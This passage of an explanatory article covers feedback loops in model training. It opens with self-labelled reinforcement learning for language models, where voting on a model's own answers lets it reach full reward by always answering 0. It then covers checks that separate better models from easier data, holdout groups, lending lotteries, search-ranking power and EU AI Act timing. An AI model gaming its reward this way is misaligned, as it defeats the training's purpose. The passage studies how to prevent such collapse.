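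A more direct approach is to make the labels follow the model less closely, which Zhang and colleagues tried in two ways. In one, a larger model reworded each problem, and the majority answer to each version became the label for the other. In the other, the votes came from a copy of the model that moved about 1% of the way towards the current model at each step, and less later on. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,100 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

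| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Vote on a reworded problem | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Vote by a slower copy | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Both methods together | 90.5% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

The model probably learned less mathematics than the GSM8K figures suggest. The original model did far better on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, even though MATH-500 is harder, so part of the gain may have come from learning to present its answers in the expected way. On the other two tests, training with correct answers still gave the best results.

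Rewording the problems kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO. It makes accidental agreement less likely, but a model that answers 0 to both versions of a problem still earns the full reward. With a slower copy of the model, training remained stable on both datasets. A constant answer earns little until the copy gives it too, which makes collapse less likely but still possible. If the model and its copy both always answered 0, further training wouldn't change them, so they would be stable in the sense used earlier.

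Fixed labels remove this possibility, unless they are all the same. Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes from the original model as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and about as effective. Models can still improve when many of the fixed labels are wrong. When Rahman and colleagues replaced 70% of the correct answers with the original model's most common wrong answers, Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science.

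But fixed labels can't improve as the model does. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhang and colleagues reached 94.0% on GSM8K using a slowly changing copy of the model and 88.4% using a copy that never changed. Wilson and colleagues also found that the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but moved training much less in the right direction.

### Rewarding variety or consistent reasoning

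Yang and colleagues keep the vote but give less weight to problems on which the model produces very few different answers. They also weight each vote by the model's confidence, using confidence data pooled from earlier steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three tests was 51.6% with ordinary voting, 52.5% with confidence weighting alone and 53.8% with the full method. The model trained on the test problems themselves, without their answers, so these figures don't measure how well it would do on new problems.

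Another option is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could fool majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their method checks whether the steps in each attempt point towards its own final answer or towards answers from other attempts. This should penalise a response that derives 68.4 grams and then answers 0, but only if another attempt answers 68.4. If every attempt answers 0, the method has no other answer to compare, so it counts every step as pointing towards 0. The researchers add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, partly to keep the answers varied enough to compare.

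With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the method that checks the reasoning reached 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 67.4% for a standard method using correct answers. Majority voting hadn't collapsed in this comparison, so the result doesn't show whether checking the reasoning would prevent a collapse.

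## Telling a better model from an easier dataset, and keeping the data varied

The model that replied "1" to every problem had obviously collapsed, as its answers showed. Most cases are less obvious because an operator typically sees only that this year's error is lower than last year's. The drop could come from a better model, less varied data, or both. Four easy checks help distinguish these explanations, though each can miss something. To find out whether the model itself changed the data, the operator needs an experiment or a careful log of past predictions.

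### Scoring both models on the same protected data

Protected data are records that the model could not have influenced and that nobody used for training. They may date from before launch or come from people whose cases the model never affected. The operator scores the old and new models on both these records and current ones. For the cancer centre described earlier, which stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, this produces four average squared errors.

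| | Patients from before the model | Patients treated under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Retrained model | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The centre's own reports would show error dropping from 0.24 to 0.20, but half of that drop came before anyone retrained the model. On the protected records, the retrained model is worse than the original because it predicts 20% survival for patients whose survival rate with radiotherapy was 40%. In the split by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the retrained model's error on existing data is 0.26 and the change from moving the data is −0.06, so steering accounts for the whole improvement.

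But suppose survival had fallen to 20% because the tumours had become resistant to radiotherapy. The four numbers would be the same, and the retrained model's prediction of 20% would be correct. Protected data go out of date, so a model that has learned about a real change will do badly on them. They also have the gaps left by the process that produced them. For example, a lender's records from before it used a model contain only people whom loan officers approved.

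### Tracking label shares and entropy

The operator can also record how often each label occurs and calculate the entropy every month or year. For the lender that refused a whole group after a factory closure, the share of defaults fell from 7.5% to 5.0% and the entropy from 0.38 to 0.29 bits. Tracking both helps because entropy is the same whether 10% or 90% of borrowers default. Small changes mean little, because with 500 loans a year and a true default rate of 5%, the observed rate varies by about one percentage point by chance.

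For a language model, the operator has to choose what to count, such as final answers or wording. Suppose a test has 100 problems, each with a different correct answer. If the operator counts final answers, a model that gets every problem right has an entropy of 6.6 bits, and a model that always answers "1" has an entropy of 0 bits, even if its wording varies. A model that gives 100 different wrong answers also scores 6.6 bits, so the operator still needs an answer key to check accuracy.

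Overall entropy can stay the same when a recommender narrows each person's viewing to a different genre, so the operator should also calculate entropy for each person or for groups defined before launch. In the intensive-care simulation, false deaths even raised the entropy of the labels. The cause of a change is even harder to identify from these figures. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) notes that most definitions of drift (change in data over time) don't distinguish which part of the underlying process changed. Different causes left different patterns in the data in Barboza's simulations, but someone who tracks only label shares would miss most of these patterns.

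### Comparing the error with that of the current average

If a share $\bar p$ of current outcomes are "yes", someone who reports $\bar p$ for every case has an average squared error of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This baseline falls as the labels become less varied, so a model that merely benefits from easier data won't pull ahead of it. The model's skill is the share of the baseline error that it removes:

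$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{error}}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

The forecaster who announced 100% raised the rate of an event from 60% to 84%, and the error fell from 0.24 to 0.16. Despite this large drop, the forecast was worse than reporting the new average rate of 84%, which would have scored $0.84\times0.16=0.134$ on the same events.

| | Error | Error of reporting the average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
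| Forecaster announces 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Forecaster announces 100% | 0.16 | 0.134 | −19% |
| Cancer centre, original model before deployment | 0.24 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Cancer centre, retrained model | 0.20 | 0.24 | 17% |

The baseline is calculated on outcomes that have already happened, so it doesn't show what the forecaster should have announced. If the forecaster had announced 84%, the rate would have been 74.4% and the error 0.20. Announcing 100% still gives the lowest possible error. The comparison shows only that the forecaster gained nothing from knowing more about the event.

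The cancer centre passes this check easily. Its skill appears to quadruple because withholding radiotherapy made the two groups of patients easier to tell apart, and predicting the average doesn't use that difference. The check is good at detecting a dataset drifting towards a single label, but it can give a higher score when a loop pushes groups further apart. AUC and calibration can mislead in the same case, as explained earlier.

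### Counting the cases that are missing

A lender that judges its model by the loans it made should also count the people who applied. In the factory example, 600 people applied in each later year and the lender recorded outcomes for 500. The recorded default rate of 5.0% doesn't reflect the uncertainty about the other 100. Had all 600 received loans, the rate could have been anywhere from 4.2%, if none of those 100 defaulted, to 20.8%, if all of them did.

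In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a credit example in which a stricter cut-off always lowers the measured loss, because fewer people get credit. At the strictest setting, nobody gets credit and the loss is zero. They therefore aim for a loss just below a chosen limit, so that a lender can't meet the target by turning everyone away.

A count of applicants leaves out people who never apply. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that patients may join or leave a hospital because of how its algorithm performs, and that clinicians may consult the algorithm only for difficult cases. In extreme cases, as Fybish and Susnjak note, a whole group can disappear from the training data. The operator then needs an outside total for comparison, such as a census or a register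 of everyone eligible for the service.

### Testing whether the model caused the change

An ordinary drift detector flags changes in the data, whatever their cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose one that looks for changes caused by predictions. For some cases, it replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, such as "yes" for everyone in the lower half of a feature's range and "no" for everyone in the upper half. After a set number of cases, it swaps the two predictions. If predictions attract or repel certain cases, the number of cases arriving in each half should rise and fall with the swaps, while changes caused by something else, such as a recession, wouldn't follow that schedule.

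In simulations of 100,000 cases each, longer gaps between swaps made weak feedback easier to detect. Without any feedback, the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this promising, but their significance threshold was 1%, so a single alarm is weak evidence of feedback. The method counts arriving cases, so it would miss a loop that changes outcomes without changing who turns up. It also gives some people predictions unrelated to them, which may be acceptable in a spam filter but not in a hospital.

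A hospital can instead leave a random group of patients without the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give women with high scores aspirin to lower their risk, so a new score trained on their records would underestimate the risk, as with hospital readmissions. Women in the holdout group get ordinary care without a score, and only their records are used to train the next one. Using women who had a score but no aspirin wouldn't work, because doctors didn't choose at random whom to leave untreated.

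The holdout group also supplies fresh protected data to replace old records as they go out of date. If the hospital compares the group's outcomes with those of other patients, it learns how the score affects patients.

The group's size is a compromise. If $N$ people need care and $n$ of them go without a score, the total cost is

$$k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n),$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for someone without a score and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for someone whose score was trained on $n$ people. A larger group makes the next score better but leaves more people without one. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that the best size was about 10,300. A second method gave 13,300, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases. They had to use synthetic data, and they are inconsistent about aspirin: the text has it leaving 63% of the risk,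 whereas the formulas have it removing 63%. The exact number therefore matters less than its scale, a few per cent of patients. Under common conditions the best size grows only with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large.

The score can also influence how patients in the holdout group are treated. Doctors who use it every day may learn which patients it flags and treat similar patients in the holdout group the same way. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other reduces this effect, at least until staff move between clinics.

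### Learning from predictions already made

An experiment isn't always possible, so operators would like to estimate a model's influence from its past predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) work out when they can. The aim is to find

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\,],$$

the average outcome for someone with features $x$ if the operator gives them the prediction $\hat y$. The "do" means that the operator sets the prediction, rather than just observing which one the person got. The proposed method is to train a second model that takes both the features and the recorded prediction as inputs.

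This fails when the features fully determine the prediction. Suppose the true outcome is $x+0.5\hat y$ and the deployed model always predicts $\hat y=x$. The formulas $1.5x$, $1.5\hat y$ and $x+0.5\hat y$ then fit every record equally well. But for a person with $x=1$ who gets a new prediction of 0, they give outcomes of 1.5, 0 and 1. More data from the deployed model won't show which formula is right, because everyone with $x=1$ gets a prediction of 1. In a simulation of this situation based on census records, adding the prediction as an input made the second model worse.

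Three features of real systems can let an operator tell a better model from an easier dataset. The most reliable is randomness. If the operator adds noise to predictions, perhaps to protect privacy, similar people get different predictions and the operator can compare their outcomes. Even a little noise was enough in the simulations, which mostly used 200,000 records. But the operator can draw conclusions only about predictions that the old model had some chance of making.

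Rounding scores into labels can also help. If a lender labels applicants "high risk" or "low risk", people just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in defaults there is probably due to the label. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the lender has to assume that the label affects them as much as it affects people near it.

The third possibility is a deployed model that is more complicated than the relationship it predicts. If the model predicts $x^2$ and the outcome would otherwise rise in a straight line with $x$, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This inference depends on knowing that the line would have been straight. If the outcome curved naturally, the same records could arise without any influence from the predictions.

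All these results assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else and that predictions change outcomes but not features. They also require a log of the predictions, which Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang say existing datasets rarely include. Operators should record each prediction, the version of the model that made it, whether anyone saw it, the decision that followed and, if the decision was partly random, its probability. Recording this information takes little effort at the time, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

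### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is how much a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

$$P=\sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\big].$$

Here $z(u)$ is the data of user $u$ under the current algorithm, and $z_f(u)$ is what that data would be under an alternative $f$. The formula averages the difference between the two over all users $U$ and takes the alternative with the largest effect. Under certain conditions, performative power limits how much a company could lower its measured error by steering users, so a company with no performative power could lower it only by learning to predict them better.

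Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this for web search without help from the search companies. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

Swapping the top two results cut the original top result's click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by 63%. On searches that displayed a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with the usual box and advertisements cut clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither.

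In every ordering tested, the first result got the most clicks, so a search engine that judged its rankings by clicks would have found support for any of these orderings. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

This is direct evidence, from real people doing their own searches, that a platform can steer its users. It doesn't show that Google uses that power to make clicks easier to predict, or that anyone's searches became less varied. The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, and the method assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone uses the next one. An experiment like this tests only a few alternatives, so it gives a minimum for performative power, and a small effect wouldn't prove that a company is unable to steer.

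### What random acceptance does to bias and noise

Experiments and logs show what a model does to the cases it handles. To keep the data varied, the operator must also keep collecting outcomes that the model would exclude. Operators usually do this through exploration, accepting at random some cases the model would refuse, as the lender in South Africa and the payments company Stripe did. Exploration adds variety to a lender's records, as fresh human text does to a language model's training data.

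Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. The model accepts 8,000, of whom 400 default, and refuses 2,000, of whom 400 would default. The true default rate among all applicants is 8%. The lender now accepts 5% of the refused applicants by lottery, and 20 of these 100 people default, as we would expect on average.

Without the lottery, the lender would estimate a default rate of 5%. Adding the 100 new loans to the rest raises the estimate only to 5.2%, or 420 defaults in 8,100 loans. But each lottery winner had a 1 in 20 chance of acceptance, so each should count 20 times. This gives $400+20\times20=800$ defaults among 10,000 applicants, which is the correct 8%. The weighting removes the bias because each person in the lottery has a 5% chance of being counted 20 times, and so counts exactly once on average.

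The estimate is noisier because a single default can now add 20 to the estimated number of defaults. The number of defaults among 100 such borrowers typically varies by about 4, so the estimated total for the refused group varies by about 80. The estimate for all applicants is 8% give or take 0.8 percentage points, about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 people. The biased estimate of 5% looks far more trustworthy because its margin is only 0.2 points.

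| Share of refused applicants accepted | Loans to them | Weight of each | Typical error in their default rate | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 8.9 points | 4 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 4.0 points | 20 |
| 20% | 400 | 5 | 2.0 points | 80 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | 400 |

The estimate in every row is right on average, but to halve the noise, the lender has to make four times as many risky loans. The weights are correct only if loan officers approve every applicant the lottery selects, including those who worry them most.

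Feng and colleagues simulated the same trade-off in monitoring a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Clinicians could book a follow-up appointment or not, and the model's accuracy dropped suddenly partway through. Randomising the choice with known probabilities helped detect the drop sooner when it affected patients with a follow-up, but delayed detection when it affected patients without one. Most patients ordinarily got no follow-up, so randomising reduced the data on patients who didn't get one. Monitoring that ignored the model's influence was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes among the slowest.

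Li and colleagues avoid a lottery by loosening the cut-off in steps. The lender starts by accepting nobody and uses new outcomes from each step to decide how far to go next. It leaves one margin for sampling error and another for changes in how people behave. The expected loss stays below the limit throughout, with a high probability chosen in advance. But the lender has to guess beforehand how strongly people might react, and it still learns nothing about applicants beyond the final cut-off.

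### Whether it is fair to decide by lottery

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that leaving patients without a score looks ethically doubtful, but argue that refusing to do so can be worse. Without a holdout group, the score becomes less accurate for everybody, whereas a holdout limits the harm to a few people. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle whether some women should be put at a disadvantage today so that others can have a better score later, or whether anyone should ask them first. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't be used where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable. They find it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care works well and mistakes are rarely serious.

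Random approval can hurt borrowers who can't repay, even though it seems kinder than random refusal because it gives people something they would otherwise not get. The 5% lottery above leads to about 20 defaults. Lenders can limit the harm by confining the lottery to applicants just below the cut-off, but they then learn nothing about those further below. Random predictions are harder to justify. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that randomizing predictions in lending would mean assigning interest rates at random, which they don't expect to see under current regulation. Participants in the search experiment had agreed to take part and could remove the extension at any time, whereas loan applicants rarely have such choices.

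### The EU's duty to address feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems' developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

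This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

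The article covers systems that "continue to learn" but doesn't specify whether these include a model that engineers retrain by hand once a year, which is how many of the loops in lending and medicine would work. It also requires developers to declare their system's accuracy and keep its performance consistent, but a system can meet both requirements while its data become less varied. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of a mismatch between training data and later data. That reading would more easily cover a model whose error rises after launch than one whose error falls because its data became easier to predict.

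The Act also relies on developers to monitor their systems after release. Its preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to handling risks from systems that continue to learn, but says it should not cover sensitive operational data held by police. A company that sells patrol software may therefore never see where officers went, and it would need that information to adjust crime records for the effect of patrols. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on monitoring after release among the documents the Commission still had to publish in July 2026.
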